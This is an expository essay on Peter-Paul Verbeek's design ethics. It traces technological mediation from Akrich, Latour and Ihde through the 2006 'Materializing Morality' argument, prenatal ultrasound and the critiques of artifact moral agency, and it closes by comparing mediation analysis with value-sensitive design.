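# Peter-Paul Verbeek's design ethics, from "Materializing Morality" (2006) to AI systems

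## Before 2006: how artifacts shape perception and action

Peter-Paul Verbeek (born 1970) is a Dutch philosopher of technology who works on the ethics of design. The central idea of his work is technological mediation, the way a technology in use helps shape how people perceive the world and act in it. A car, for example, affects how far from work its driver can live and how much of the countryside the driver hears and smells on the way. In 2006 Verbeek concluded from such effects that designers "materialize morality" whether or not they mean to. He had developed the idea of mediation over the preceding years, largely by combining existing work from a French sociology of everyday machines and an American philosophy of instruments.

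He did this work at the University of Twente. He became rector of the University of Amsterdam on 1 October 2022 and was due to leave the post on 31 August 2026, according to the university's *UvA rector Peter-Paul Verbeek appointed president of the KNAW* (2026). He has been president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences since 1 September 2026, the starting date given in the InterAcademy Partnership's profile *Peter-Paul Verbeek*.

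### Function and script

In *Materializing Morality* (2006), Verbeek argues that engineering ethics misses much of how artifacts affect behavior when it considers only the goals of a design and the quality of its functioning. A plastic coffee cup and a porcelain one have the same function, for example, but people throw the plastic cup away and wash the porcelain one. The narrower approach rests on a view close to common sense, that people make technologies to solve a problem or fill a need. A critic who holds this view asks whether the purpose is good and whether the device serves it well and safely, which is a matter of risk assessment. Verbeek accepts both questions but thinks they are not enough.

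The sociologist Madeleine Akrich supplied a word for this surplus. In a chapter of Bijker and Law's collection *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), Akrich pointed out that designers cannot avoid guessing at their users' tastes, skills, motives, and even political prejudices, and that they build these guesses into the object. Akrich called this "inscribing" and the result a "script," by analogy with film. In the sense Verbeek adopted, a script is the action that an artifact invites or demands from its user. A speed bump demands that drivers slow down, and a plastic cup invites disposal because it cannot survive many washings. Verbeek insists that artifacts influence action physically as well as through meaning. Drivers slow down for a traffic sign because of what it means, but for a speed bump because hitting it fast could damage their shock absorbers.

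Akrich recognized that users may depart from the script. Her chapter follows a solar lighting kit (a panel, a battery and a lamp) from its French designers to its users in Africa. The designers worried about tampering, so they chose nonstandard plugs and watertight batteries and left out a separate switch. They kept the wires short because long ones would have reduced performance. Each decision made sense as a design choice, but users struggled to fit the kit into rooms of different sizes, and outside the capital they could not buy the right lamps or batteries. The contractor who installed the kits also forbade them to call in a local electrician. Akrich admits that the importance of the plugs had not occurred to her before she left Paris. It became clear only when real users took the place of the one the designers had imagined, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting a product's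 influence from its design drawings.

Bruno Latour, a French philosopher and anthropologist, contributed two further concepts, delegation and prescription. In delegation, a designer deliberately hands a task to an artifact. (Verbeek also uses Akrich's word, inscription.) *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992) illustrates this with a door in Paris that visitors keep leaving open. The building's managers could train every visitor, pay a porter or fit a spring. The spring is cheap and doesn't depend on a porter staying awake, but it slams the door, so visitors must pass quickly and keep their distance from one another. A hydraulic closer is gentler and takes its energy from whoever pushes the door. Latour uses prescription to mean the behaviour that a device imposes on people in return, and he regards it as the moral dimension of mechanisms. In a similar example, a car's alarm sounds until the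 driver buckles up. Latour attributes the obedience to the driver, the car, its engineers and the police together, rather than to the driver or the car alone.

The other piece is Latour's account of how artifacts change a user's aim. He uses the term "programs of action" for both people's intentions and devices' functions. In the 1999 chapter *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, his example is an angry person who wants to injure someone and picks up a gun. Latour argues that person and gun form a new unit with a new goal, to kill, and he calls this change a translation. He rejects both the view that the gun merely serves the person's existing goal and the view that it takes control. Verbeek's milder example is a person who wants to prepare meals quickly and uses a microwave oven, which heats food quickly. The person might end up regularly eating instant meals alone, an outcome that was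 neither part of their plan nor in the oven's specification. Verbeek offers no data on eating habits, so the example illustrates the kind of effect he means but doesn't show how common it is.

### Ihde on instruments and perception

Latour and Akrich write mainly about what people do. Verbeek turned to Don Ihde for an account of what people perceive. Ihde is the American philosopher who began postphenomenology, a school that studies relations between people, particular technologies and the world. He started from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's analysis of tools. A person driving in a nail attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer. Heidegger calls a tool used in this way "ready-to-hand". If the hammer breaks, the person notices it again, and it no longer connects them to the work.

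Ihde distinguishes several relations between people and technologies, and Verbeek treats two of them as forms of mediation. In the embodiment relation, the user looks through the artifact, as through a pair of glasses, and it works almost as part of the body. In the hermeneutic relation, the user looks at the artifact and interprets what it shows. A thermometer, for example, gives a number rather than a sensation of heat or cold, and the number is meaningful only to someone who knows how to read it.

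According to Ihde, a technology that mediates perception always strengthens some aspects of what a person perceives and weakens others, which he calls amplification and reduction. An infrared camera hides most of what the naked eye sees of a tree, but it shows whether the tree is healthy, which the naked eye can't see. Ihde calls this shaping of perception "technological intentionality". In phenomenology, "intentionality" means directedness, the fact that experience is always experience of something, and Ihde's point is that instruments help direct it. The term can mislead newcomers because it suggests that machines have plans.

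One technology can have different uses and meanings in different settings, so the instrument alone does not determine how it shapes perception and action. Ihde calls this multistability. Verbeek's example is the telephone, which he says its developers meant as an aid for the hard of hearing. It could help people keep friendships going over long distances only because they took it up as a means of communication. The concept would hold even if this history were wrong, because it requires only that use can depart from design.

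### What Verbeek added

Verbeek joined the two accounts in *What Things Do* (2005), the English edition of a book published in Dutch in 2000. In part of the book, he argues against earlier philosophers, Karl Jaspers and the later Heidegger, who had described technology as a single force that estranges people from the world and from themselves. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Albert Borgmann picks out Verbeek's objection to Heidegger's treatment of a power station on the Rhine. Heidegger thought the power station followed from a modern outlook in which the river is a resource. Verbeek thinks this gets the order backwards and leaves out actual technologies. He builds instead on Heidegger's early analysis of tools.

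Verbeek himself proposes that perception and action are two sides of one relation between people and their world. Perception is how the world is present to people, and action is how people are present in their world. An artifact in use can alter both at once. Verbeek's essay *Artifacts and Attachment* (2005) uses the car as an example. The car changes action by letting people live far from their work and keep up friendships outside their neighbourhood. It changes perception by replacing the sounds and smells of the landscape with rapidly changing views. Cycling the same route gives the commuter a different relation to the meadows and the cows.

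The essay also criticizes the notion of a script because it covers only action and makes mediation sound like a property of the artifact. Verbeek locates mediation in the relation between artifact and user. For example, a revolving door designed to keep out draughts gives people who can walk through it a draught-free building, but it makes the same building inaccessible to people in wheelchairs. Nobody delegated that second effect to the door, so an analyst who looked only for what designers had inscribed would miss it.

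In 2006 Verbeek set the combined vocabulary out in two columns, which the table below follows with examples added.

| | Perception | Action |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology contributes | Technological intentionality | Script |
| What happens | Transformation of perception | Translation of action |
| Structure of the change | Amplification and reduction | Invitation and inhibition |
| Example | An infrared camera shows a tree's health and hides most of its visible features | A microwave oven encourages quick solitary meals and discourages shared ones |

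Verbeek's counterpart to Ihde's amplification and reduction of perception is "invitation and inhibition", in which a technology encourages some actions and discourages others. Designers can deliberately build in influences on either perception or action (delegation), and both kinds of influence depend on the setting (multistability). The parallel is imperfect, because glasses work by escaping notice, while a speed bump affects drivers because they notice it.

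Design was already part of this thinking. *Artifacts and Attachment* grew out of the ideas of Eternally Yours, a Dutch association of industrial designers who worried that people discard products that still work. One of their answers was a velvet sofa with an invisibly stitched pattern that appears as the fabric wears, giving the owner a reason to keep it. Verbeek concluded from such examples that a product's material form can encourage attachment in a way that neither its function nor its image can, since another product could always offer the same function or image.

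Reviewers disagreed about how much of this was new. Selinger (2005), in *Towards a Postphenomenology of Artifacts*, praises the book but rejects its claim to be more radical than Ihde. Verbeek holds that people and their world "constitute" each other, and that Ihde's scheme of person, technology and world seems to treat them as separate things that only later come into contact. Selinger replies that Ihde had been writing about mutual shaping all along. Borgmann argues that talk of constitution is ordinary realism if one can sort out what the person and the world each contribute, and empty if one cannot. Feenberg (2009), in *Review of P.-P. Verbeek, What things do*, calls Verbeek's synthesis "a starting point rather than a destination".

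For design, Borgmann's other criticism matters more. Verbeek writes that a CD player lets people involve themselves intensely with Bach's cello suites. Borgmann agrees that they can, but asks whether they do. That is an empirical question, and the vocabulary cannot settle it. In a passage Borgmann quotes, Verbeek concedes that philosophical analysis cannot establish which relations between people and products will actually arise. The table shows an analyst where to look, but finding out whether an effect occurs, and how strong it is, takes observation.

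### Prenatal ultrasound

Verbeek's fullest example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. In *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, he argues that a scan can considerably affect the parents' moral situation even when it is physically harmless. The functional view leaves little to discuss because it treats the scanner as a safe device that makes a fetus visible.

The relation is hermeneutic because the scanner converts reflected sound waves into a picture that somebody has to interpret. The conversion makes some things more prominent. A fetus that by Verbeek's figures measures 8.5 centimetres at eleven weeks can look as large as a newborn on the screen, and the parents may learn its sex and start using a name. The conversion also leaves out other things, above all the mother's body, so the fetus seems to float alone in space. Verbeek concludes that the image presents the fetus as a separate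 person.

It also presents the fetus as a possible patient. The scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of the fold at the back of the neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. Parents then see the fetus in terms of health and disease, and a condition they would once have discovered at birth becomes one they could prevent by ending the pregnancy. The measurement gives only a probability, so parents who want certainty must decide whether to have amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. Verbeek put the risk of miscarriage from this test at about 1 in 250. In the Dutch practice he described, a second scan followed at twenty weeks, when more defects are visible and abortion is still legal under certain conditions.

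The scan thus changes how parents act by changing what they perceive. In the table's terms, it invites further testing and a decision, and it inhibits simply waiting for the child. Refusing the scan does not restore the earlier situation, because refusal is now also a choice, which others may call irresponsible. Verbeek suggests that even parents who want only a due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face.

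Ultrasound is multistable in Verbeek's account. Seeing the fetus as a patient may make abortion more likely. Seeing it as a person may make abortion less likely, which is why anti-abortion campaigners use the images. To describe how parents experience scans, Verbeek draws on several earlier studies. But his evidence for an effect on the number of abortions is a Dutch newspaper report from December 2006 about less severe defects such as a harelip, which is thin support for a causal claim. His more secure claim is that parents face a decision that did not exist before the scan, and he notes that many of them never explicitly chose to face it.

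## The 2006 article: design as a moral activity, and two ways to anticipate its effects

People designed the scanner that confronts parents with this decision, as well as the speed bump and the plastic cup. Akrich and Latour had used the concept of a script mainly to describe what such things do in use. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek asked what designers should do about these effects. The article appeared in May 2006, in an issue of *Science, Technology, & Human Values* on ethics and engineering design. By March 2026, Scopus listed 559 citations of it.

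### From influence to responsibility

Set out in order, Verbeek's argument has six steps:

1. Ethics is about the question of how to act.
2. Technologies in use always help to shape how people act, because they invite some actions and inhibit others.
3. Technologies therefore give "material answers" to the question of how to act.
4. Designers help to determine what those answers are, usually while thinking only of what the product is for.
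5. Designers are therefore doing "ethics by other means". They materialize morality whether or not they mean to.
6. They therefore have a responsibility to anticipate how their products will influence users, as well as whether the products will work.

The third step is the weakest. Ethicists who ask how to act want to know how people ought to act, whereas a speed bump affects how people do act. Ice on the road slows drivers too, and nobody would call it an answer to a moral question. The difference is that somebody chose to put the bump there and could have chosen otherwise. A more modest version of the argument needs only that choice: designers make decisions that affect what users do to themselves and to others, so other people can fairly ask them to justify those decisions. This version still supports the sixth step, but only for effects that a designer could have foreseen. Much therefore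 depends on whether prediction is possible, which is the subject of most of the article's second half. (Whether artifacts are themselves moral agents is a separate question, which Verbeek took up in later work.)

Designers can act on this responsibility in two ways. The minimal approach is to check whether a product will have undesirable influences. The designer of a microwave oven, for example, could ask whether it will lead people to eat alone. The more ambitious approach is to build in influences that the designer considers desirable, so that morality becomes part of the product's function. Anyone who thinks designers should check products for safety will find the minimal approach hard to reject, because it extends the same check to another kind of effect. The ambitious approach also assumes that designers or their clients are entitled to decide how other people should behave. Dutch philosophers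 and designers had been arguing about that assumption for more than ten years.

### Achterhuis's plea for moralizing technology

The argument began with Hans Achterhuis, a philosopher at the University of Twente. According to Dorrestijn's master's thesis on technology and behavior, *Bestaanskunst in de technologische cultuur* (2004), Achterhuis first proposed the "moralizing of devices" in 1992 and returned to it in a public lecture in 1994. He meant that designers should deliberately make artifacts that steer people toward behavior held to be good. Dutch public information campaigns relied on citizens' consciences, but Bruinsma (1995), in *Ethische noties in het ontwerpen*, quotes Achterhuis as saying that moral appeals to individuals either fail or have the opposite effect. He preferred a car that won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt. Similarly, a water-saving showerhead could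 replace the advice not to shower too long, and a turnstile could replace the reminder to buy a ticket.

The reaction was fierce. In the heat of the debate, Dorrestijn reports, some critics called the proposal totalitarian and even fascist.

One objection was that steering people with devices takes away their freedom, and with it their dignity. The critics added that conduct without freedom is not moral conduct. Swierstra (1999), in *Moeten artefacten moreel gerehabiliteerd?*, puts this point in Kantian terms. Immanuel Kant distinguished acting from duty, out of respect for other people, from merely acting in conformity with duty. A passenger who buys a ticket only because the turnstile would otherwise stay shut has merely acted in conformity with duty. Swierstra contrasts Kant with the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who designed a prison, the Panopticon, whose architecture would force inmates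 to improve morally. A utilitarian cares that people follow rules that serve the general interest, and cares little about why they do.

The two sides disagree about what moralizing technology should produce. A showerhead can save water without making anybody more considerate. Achterhuis stressed results, so he could have accepted the water savings as enough, but he also wrote that such designs could make people act morally. Dorrestijn objects that being made to act morally is not the same as behaving morally, and that the proposal moves moral responsibility from users to designers.

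The other objection was that designers who solve moral problems by building the solutions into products take over work that belongs to democratic politics. The critics feared this would lead to technocracy. In a related complaint, made in a panel discussion that Bruinsma chaired, the graphic designer Lies Ros said that Achterhuis divided humanity into a stupid kind, who need moral devices, and a more intelligent kind, who make them.

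Others on the panel doubted that designers have so much power. Petran Kockelkoren, another Twente philosopher, described a "green" commission from a manufacturer of disposable lighters. The designer had to keep toxic tin residue off the casing, and nobody asked whether the world needed disposable lighters. The product designer Eibert Draisma thought a designer should have the nerve to refuse such a job, but Bruinsma pointed out that ten others may be waiting to take it. Swierstra (1997) warned similarly in *From Critique to Responsibility* that individual engineers could end up with far more responsibility than influence. This is a problem even for the minimal demand, since a designer who discovers an undesirable influence may have no authority to remove it.

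### Verbeek's replies

Verbeek answers the objection that design can limit people's freedom by comparing design with law. The law limits freedom considerably, yet few people protest against laws against murder, so he sees no reason to protest against a speed bump where children often play. He adds that a technology can also attract people to an action without forcing them.

The comparison deals with dignity better than with Kant's point. A driver can break a speed limit, and one who keeps to it may do so out of concern for the children. An automatic speed limiter removes both possibilities. In *Morality in Design*, Verbeek (2008) returned to the problem and proposed a different concept of freedom. Roads, engines and speed cameras influence every decision about how fast to drive, so if freedom meant the absence of influence, nobody could act freely. He instead defines freedom as a person's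 ability to relate to what determines him or her. This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete independence from technology, but critics of a speed limiter can accept that roads and engines always influence drivers and still object to a device that leaves the driver nothing to decide.

Verbeek partly accepts the charge of technocracy, conceding that laws come about democratically and that the moralizing of technology does not. But he denies that designers should therefore ignore the influence of their products. If they did, the influence would still exist and they alone would be responsible for it, which would itself be a form of technocracy. He concludes that we lack a democratic way to moralize technology. In 2008 he argued more strongly that the public should have a say in designers' decisions because those decisions have public consequences.

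### Does unavoidable influence justify steering?

These replies rest on the premise that technologies always influence what people do, so, as Verbeek writes, "we had better try to give this influence a desirable form."

The premise works well against people who assume that a car without a speed limiter doesn't influence how they drive, because, as Verbeek points out, wide roads, gentle bends and powerful engines already invite drivers to go too fast. Opponents of the limiter may still prefer the present arrangement, but they can't defend it on the grounds that it is neutral.

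However, this does not justify any particular attempt at steering. Teachers cannot avoid influencing their pupils' political opinions, but that does not entitle them to campaign in class. Deliberate steering differs from accidental influence because one party chooses an outcome for another and works toward it. The strength of the influence also matters, since a wide road makes speeding easy while a speed limiter makes it impossible. Each case therefore needs its own justification, and Verbeek says it is not self-evident that every attempt to steer behavior is acceptable. Dorrestijn describes an alcohol lock with a fairly narrow justification. In a trial announced in 2003, only people whom the police had repeatedly caught driving drunk would have to blow into a device before their car would start. Putting the same lock in every car would need a different justification.

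A common way to limit steering is to let people opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend "nudges" that allow this, such as a photocopier that copies on both sides unless the user changes the setting. Dorrestijn and Verbeek (2013), in *Technology, Wellbeing, and Freedom*, find opt-outs helpful in practice but think they wrongly suggest that people could avoid the influence of design. They follow the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who understood freedom as a practice of reflecting on the conditions of one's life and trying to change them. On this view, designers who steer behavior should also equip users to take a critical and creative attitude to the product. This standard is more useful than the claim that influence is unavoidable, because we can check whether a given device's users can notice its influence and do something about it. Dorrestijn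 and Verbeek do not say how much opportunity to do so is enough.

### Where a product's influence comes from

Verbeek thinks the moral objections are much easier to answer than the practical problem that designers cannot simply build a chosen influence into a product. In his account, a product's influence comes from what designers delegate to it, from how users interpret and use it, and from the technology itself, which produces effects nobody intended.

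Users can undo a delegation, as they did with the energy-saving light bulb, an example Verbeek added in 2008. People put the bulbs in places they had previously left unlit, such as gardens and the fronts of houses, and according to the Dutch studies he cites, energy consumption went up. His example of emergence is the revolving door, which shuts out wheelchair users even when people use it as its designers intended.

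The bulb's effect was much harder to predict than the door's. The bulb's designers would have had to guess what households would do with cheaper light. The door's effect follows from its shape and the size of a wheelchair, so its designers could have discovered it by asking one wheelchair user. An unintended effect may still be easy to foresee if the designers consult the right people.

Verbeek proposes coping with this uncertainty through mediation analysis, in which the designer makes an informed prediction of how a product will shape perception and action. The designer asks what the product will amplify and reduce in users' perception, and which actions it will invite and inhibit. The designer then judges these influences morally and considers that judgment alongside the product's function when setting the specifications. An individual designer can do this by imagination, or a larger group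 can do it together.

### Anticipation by imagination

Verbeek's example of the individual method is Eternally Yours, the designers' association that wanted people to stop discarding products that still work. The group distinguished a product's technical life, which ends when it breaks beyond repair, from its economic life, which ends when newer models make it outdated, and its psychological life, which ends when it no longer suits its owner's taste. Eternally Yours considered the psychological life span the most important and looked for ways to prolong it. For instance, it compared how materials age. Most people find leather more beautiful after some use, while polished chromium looks worn out at the first scratch. Sigrid Smits applied the idea in the upholstery of the velvet sofa whose stitched pattern appears with wear. The group also studied repair and upgrading services, which can keep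 people from replacing a product too soon.

Sven Adolph's heater instead gives the user something to do. Central heating has freed people from gathering and chopping wood, but they now handle the equipment so little that they are unlikely to become attached to it. Adolph surrounded an electric heating element with several concentric ceramic shells of different heights, each with a vertical opening. Users arrange the shells to direct the warmth where they want it. The heater stands in the middle of the room rather than under a windowsill, and people sit around it as they would around a campfire. Verbeek expects owners to grow more attached to Smits's sofa and Adolph's heater than to other sofas and heaters, and so to be less inclined to throw them away.

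He reports no evidence that this happened. The article contains no interviews with owners and no comparison of how long people kept these products and ordinary ones. The examples show that designers can start from an influence they have imagined, but not that the influence occurs. Designers may picture users who differ from the real ones, as the makers of the solar lighting kit that Akrich studied did. The panel that Bruinsma chaired heard about a design with a similar risk, a car paint that gradually wears away to reveal odd colors underneath. The philosopher Rik Roelfzema liked the idea that a car would become more personal the harder its owner washed it, but Bruinsma suspected that this would ask too much of the average car owner. A design that succeeds could also have side effects. People who enjoy sitting around an electric heater might leave it on for longer, much as owners of efficient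 bulbs lit their gardens.

### Augmented constructive technology assessment

The group method adapts constructive technology assessment (CTA), a procedure in which the parties affected assess a technology while it is still in design, so that the design can change. Verbeek takes it from work that Johan Schot, Arie Rip and Thomas Misa published in the 1990s. CTA rests on a comparison with evolution, in which engineers produce variations and a "selection environment" of markets and government regulations determines which survive. Designers, unlike nature, can look ahead to the selection and avoid putting effort into something that consumers or regulators will reject. CTA organizes this foresight through meetings. With Verbeek's addition, the procedure has four steps:

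1. The organizers bring together everyone with a stake in the product, such as users, pressure groups, designers and companies.
2. The participants use the vocabulary of mediation to anticipate how the product will influence perception and action.
3. They assess the design, including these expected influences, and try to reach a consensus on it.
4. The designers change the specifications in line with the outcome.

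Ordinary CTA lacks the second step. Verbeek criticizes it for concentrating on how the people involved interact to produce a technology, and paying too little attention to what the technology will do once people use it. An open and fair meeting can therefore overlook an important influence because nobody has put it on the agenda. For example, Verbeek noted in 2008 that because young people could call each other by mobile phone at any time, they were making fewer appointments. A meeting about an early mobile phone might have covered its price and range. If the organizers had also asked what the phone would inhibit, somebody might have thought of appointments, though they might equally have missed this effect.

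Verbeek expects the augmented procedure to reveal more influences than a designer working alone would find, which is plausible given the case of the revolving door. However, he describes no meeting where anyone tried it, so the article does not show whether the vocabulary helps participants predict actual use better than an ordinary discussion would.

Verbeek also offers the procedure as his answer to the problem of democracy, though he claims only that it could remove part of the fear of technocracy. The parallel with legislation is loose, because voters can remove a legislator, whereas the organizers of a CTA decide whom to invite. Verbeek does not explain how they should choose or what should happen if the participants cannot agree. Dorrestijn's more basic doubt was whether people can first deliberate and then carry out the plan, as such procedures assume. In practice, inventors do not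 wait for the outcome, and the people who deliberate already depend on technologies that have shaped their needs and wishes.

### Unforeseen uses and trade-offs

Verbeek admits that neither method can predict every influence, since users may do things with a product that nobody imagined, so he expects a well-informed conjecture at most. Even a correct prediction can leave designers with a difficult choice, and his example is again automatic speed limiting. In a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg in 1999 and 2000, which Dorrestijn describes, a device in the boot located the car and held it to the local limit, for example 30 or 50 kilometers an hour. It is easy to predict that such a device will slow cars down, but hard to decide whether this is worth the loss of an experience of freedom that, judging by the fierce resistance to speed limiting, matters a great deal to some drivers. Designers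 can use mediation analysis to identify both effects but not to weigh them. Verbeek assigns such trade-offs to "a separate moral decision-making process" but does not say how it would work.

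## 2008 to 2022: moral agency, new design tools and value-sensitive design

In 2006 Verbeek argued that designers have a responsibility for what their products do, but he left open whether the products themselves have any share in morality. He answered this most fully in *Moralizing Technology* (2011), where he argued that moral agency belongs to combinations of people and things rather than to people alone.

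### Moral agency and its critics

Philosophers usually require a moral agent to be able to form intentions and to be free to carry them out. Artifacts seem to meet neither condition, so Verbeek reinterprets both. He draws on the phenomenological sense of "intentionality", which is directedness. Someone who looks at a landscape through binoculars is directed at it in a way that depends on the binoculars, so Verbeek concludes that the person and the binoculars share the intentionality. He defines freedom, as he had in 2008, as a person's ability to relate to what determines him or her. Because people exercise this ability among technologies, he ascribes freedom to people and technologies together, though he accepts that a thing without a mind cannot be free by itself. On this account, when one person shoots another, the agent is the person together with the gun.

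Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn had argued in 2011 that artifacts are neutral tools. Peterson renewed his criticism in a symposium that Selinger introduced in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* (2012). He pointed out that the Matterhorn, like a technology, gives climbers experiences they could not otherwise have. If shaping experience is enough for a share in intentionality, the mountain has a share too, yet nobody thinks this makes it morally interesting. Peterson was also puzzled that Verbeek assigned the shooting to the person and the gun together while insisting that human responsibility was undiminished. This seemed to require two agents for one act, the shooter and the shooter-with-gun.

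Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft, added that the parts of a whole need not share its properties. For example, it does not follow from his ability to think that his leg can think. He also doubted that Verbeek needed the claim, since we can say that people make laws, that laws shape behavior and that we can judge them morally, all without calling laws moral agents.

In *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) return to the example of the binoculars, arguing that they set the conditions for seeing but only the person sees. They also compare a killer who uses a gun with one who picks up a sharp stone. Both objects shape the act in the same way, so Verbeek would have to count the stone as part of a moral agent too. His account also puts a knife on the same level as a self-driving car, which at least imitates some intelligent behavior.

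Verbeek replied in the symposium that he had never meant that things are moral agents. In his view, human beings in isolation are not moral agents either, because moral decisions always come out of interaction with things. He again cited ultrasound, which nobody developed to change abortion practice, so its makers' intentions cannot explain the decision that expectant parents now face. He added that recognizing the scanner's role makes people more responsible, because they can then redesign the scanner or the practices around it.

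The ultrasound example shows that an artifact can matter morally in ways nobody intended. But it doesn't answer the Matterhorn example, since nobody intended the mountain's effects either. The scanner differs from the mountain because people can redesign it, which is a fact about people. That is a good reason to examine scanners closely, but not to treat them as parts of agents. Van de Poel's comparison with laws accounts for the same moral significance without that assumption.

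### What remains of the duty to anticipate

Even if the critics are right that artifacts are not agents, designers still have a duty, because the modest version of the 2006 argument requires only that effects be foreseeable. If anything, their duty is then greater, since only people can bear it. Arzroomchilar and Novotný make a similar point about the energy-saving bulb. People, unlike the bulb, could have foreseen that cheap light would lead to more lighting and could have taken precautions. They conclude that artifacts are tools, but much more powerful ones than we used to think, and that we should therefore develop them more carefully. Van de Poel also largely accepted Verbeek's practical conclusions.

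Ihde was friendlier to the book than Peterson, but his objection poses a greater challenge to the duty. He doubted that any scheme simple enough to use could guide designers in building good influences into products, because technologies are multistable and do not always turn out as designers intend. Verbeek again conceded the unpredictability, but answered that industrial designers have methods for making an "educated guess" about how people will use a product, and that anyone who knows about mediation ought to make one.

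### Sorting influences by force and visibility

In 2011, Nynke Tromp, Paul Hekkert and Verbeek published a classification that can help in guessing how a product will influence its users. It sorts these influences by how strong they are and how visible they are to the user, as Verbeek (2013) explains in *Technology design as experimental ethics*.

| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Coercive: a speed bump forces drivers to slow down | Decisive: a multistory building without an elevator makes people take the stairs |
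| Weak | Persuasive: a beep suggests that a driver fasten the seat belt | Seductive: a coffee machine in a company's hall draws people into informal conversation |

Designers can use the table to find alternatives. A town that wants slower traffic could install speed bumps, or it could paint lines that make the road look narrower, which Verbeek counts as seduction. People can hardly relate to an influence they do not notice, so under his definition of freedom, strong hidden influences ought to worry him most. However, he does not rank the four types, and says their acceptability depends on the circumstances. He expects many people to mind the painted lines less than smells and colors that secretly get customers to buy more than they intended.

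The same product can belong in different cells of the table for different people. Verbeek says that a driver can easily ignore the seat-belt beep, but the alarm in Latour's example sounded until the driver gave in. Most visitors may never notice that an architect has decided they will climb stairs, while a visitor in a wheelchair notices at once. A designer therefore has to fill in the table with particular users in mind.

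Verbeek built the four types into a larger tool for mediation analysis. Designers also consider whether an influence acts on the body, on what people know, or through their surroundings. It may affect an individual's experience or actions, or a group's shared interpretations or practices. Combined with the four types, these give 48 possibilities. Designers then evaluate the influences they intend, the unintended ones they can foresee, the type of each influence and its eventual outcomes. For example, a speed bump might unintentionally attract skateboarders, which would do little to improve road safety.

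Verbeek's worked example is a system for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), who have to exercise enough to slow the disease without overexerting themselves. Sensors on the body record activity and physical condition, and a website gives the patient advice. An ordinary assessment would cover safety, reliability and intrusiveness. Verbeek also anticipates that constant monitoring could make patients see their whole lives in medical terms, and that patients could get more control over their treatment but more of the blame when it goes wrong. Nurses might spend less time talking with patients and more time keeping the system running. Designers could respond by letting patients check their condition no more than twice a day, and the hospital could require regular visits to a nurse or doctor. The predicted effects are plausible conjectures of the kind Verbeek recommends,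 but he reports no observations of patients that would confirm them.

The tool is more specific than the questions he proposed in 2006. Even so, in *Navigating ethics-informed methods at the intersection of design and philosophy of technology*, Ozkaramanli, Smits and colleagues (2024) include Verbeek's guidelines among those that may be too vague for designers to act on. They suggest that philosophers and designers develop the techniques together, but note that such collaborations are rare.

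### From checklists to ethical-constructive assessment

Remote care was also the main source of examples for Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek (2015), who in *Beyond checklists* turned the augmented CTA of 2006 into an explicitly ethical procedure. They were responding to a proposal by Palm and Hansson, under which assessors compare a new technology with a list of ethical issues drawn up in advance. Such a list is efficient and transparent, but Kiran and his coauthors see three faults in it:

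- Assessors who look only for harms overlook improvements. Nurses who care for patients at a distance cannot see them, for instance, and so cannot judge them hastily by their appearance.
- A fixed list takes ethical principles as given, although a new technology may change them.
- A universal list ignores differences between technologies, between users and between the places where people use them.

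In their alternative, ethical-constructive technology assessment (eCTA), they ask assessors to follow four principles:

1. Study how the technology will affect users' everyday lives and moral habits, as well as society at large.
2. Accompany the technology while people develop, introduce and use it, instead of judging it from outside, because technologies have already shaped the standards of anyone who judges.
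3. Attend to what users make of the technology as well as to its design, and stay open to local circumstances and changing norms.
4. Consider what kind of person the technology helps its users to become, and how people take responsibility for this by using it, using it selectively or refusing it.

The last principle is the least familiar. Oudshoorn had studied heart patients whose doctors gave them a portable device to record irregular heart rhythms. Some left it off at work and on public transport because its beeps would have revealed their illness to everyone around them. Kiran and his coauthors see these patients as deciding what kind of patient to be, though a manufacturer might call it misuse. They want designers to hear from such patients, and from people who refuse a device altogether, in CTA workshops. They add that some patients have little choice, for instance when an insurer pays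 for remote care but not for visits.

Kiran and his coauthors mainly ask how a technology could get a desirable role in society, rather than whether society should allow it. That question is useful to a hospital that has already bought the equipment, but less so to people who think the hospital should not have bought it. The second principle raises a further difficulty, because if a technology changes the standards by which people judge it, they may come to approve of a bad arrangement simply because they are used to it. Kiran and his coauthors let existing ethical theories inform the discussion, which offers some protection, but those theories then serve part of the purpose that Palm and Hansson gave to the list. The examples, mainly from earlier fieldwork on telecare, show what a list can miss, but not whether a workshop run on the four principles would catch it.

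### Value-sensitive design

By 2015 value-sensitive design (VSD), another method for bringing ethics into design, was much better known. Batya Friedman and colleagues had begun to develop it in the 1990s to account for human values throughout the design process. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel uses the title as a collective name for such methods. In VSD, designers consider both direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but do not use it. For example, a hospital's record system affects patients who never use it.

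Smits, van Goor and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating value mediation in patients with chronic low-back pain using virtual reality*, describe the three kinds of investigation in VSD:

- In the conceptual investigation, designers identify the stakeholders and the values that matter to them.
- In the empirical investigation, they study how the technology affects stakeholders' experience of those values.
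- In the technical investigation, they study similar technologies to find out how the new one could embody the values.

VSD prescribes no order, but designers generally start with the concepts and finish with the technology.

Verbeek did not cite VSD in 2006, and he and others worked out the connection later. Both approaches are meant to get designers to take moral responsibility for a product before it exists. But designers who use VSD typically begin with values and look for a product that supports them, while designers who use mediation analysis begin with a proposed product and try to anticipate how it will affect people.

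A technology may also change its users' values. Kiran and his coauthors say that the contraceptive pill, by separating sex from procreation, contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. If its developers had listed society's values beforehand, their own product would have helped make the list out of date. Smits and her colleagues therefore criticize value-sensitive design for treating values as stable. They argue that using a technology can change which values matter to people, what people mean by a value, how they rank it against others, and what they think it requires in practice. A design that fitted the original list may then no longer suit its users.

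Defenders of VSD can reply that its theory already covers this. According to *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, VSD is committed to an "interactional" stance, on which people shape technologies and technologies in turn shape people and society. The page also distinguishes designers' values from stakeholders' values and from the values the technology explicitly supports, so the theory does not imply that the three must agree or stay the same.

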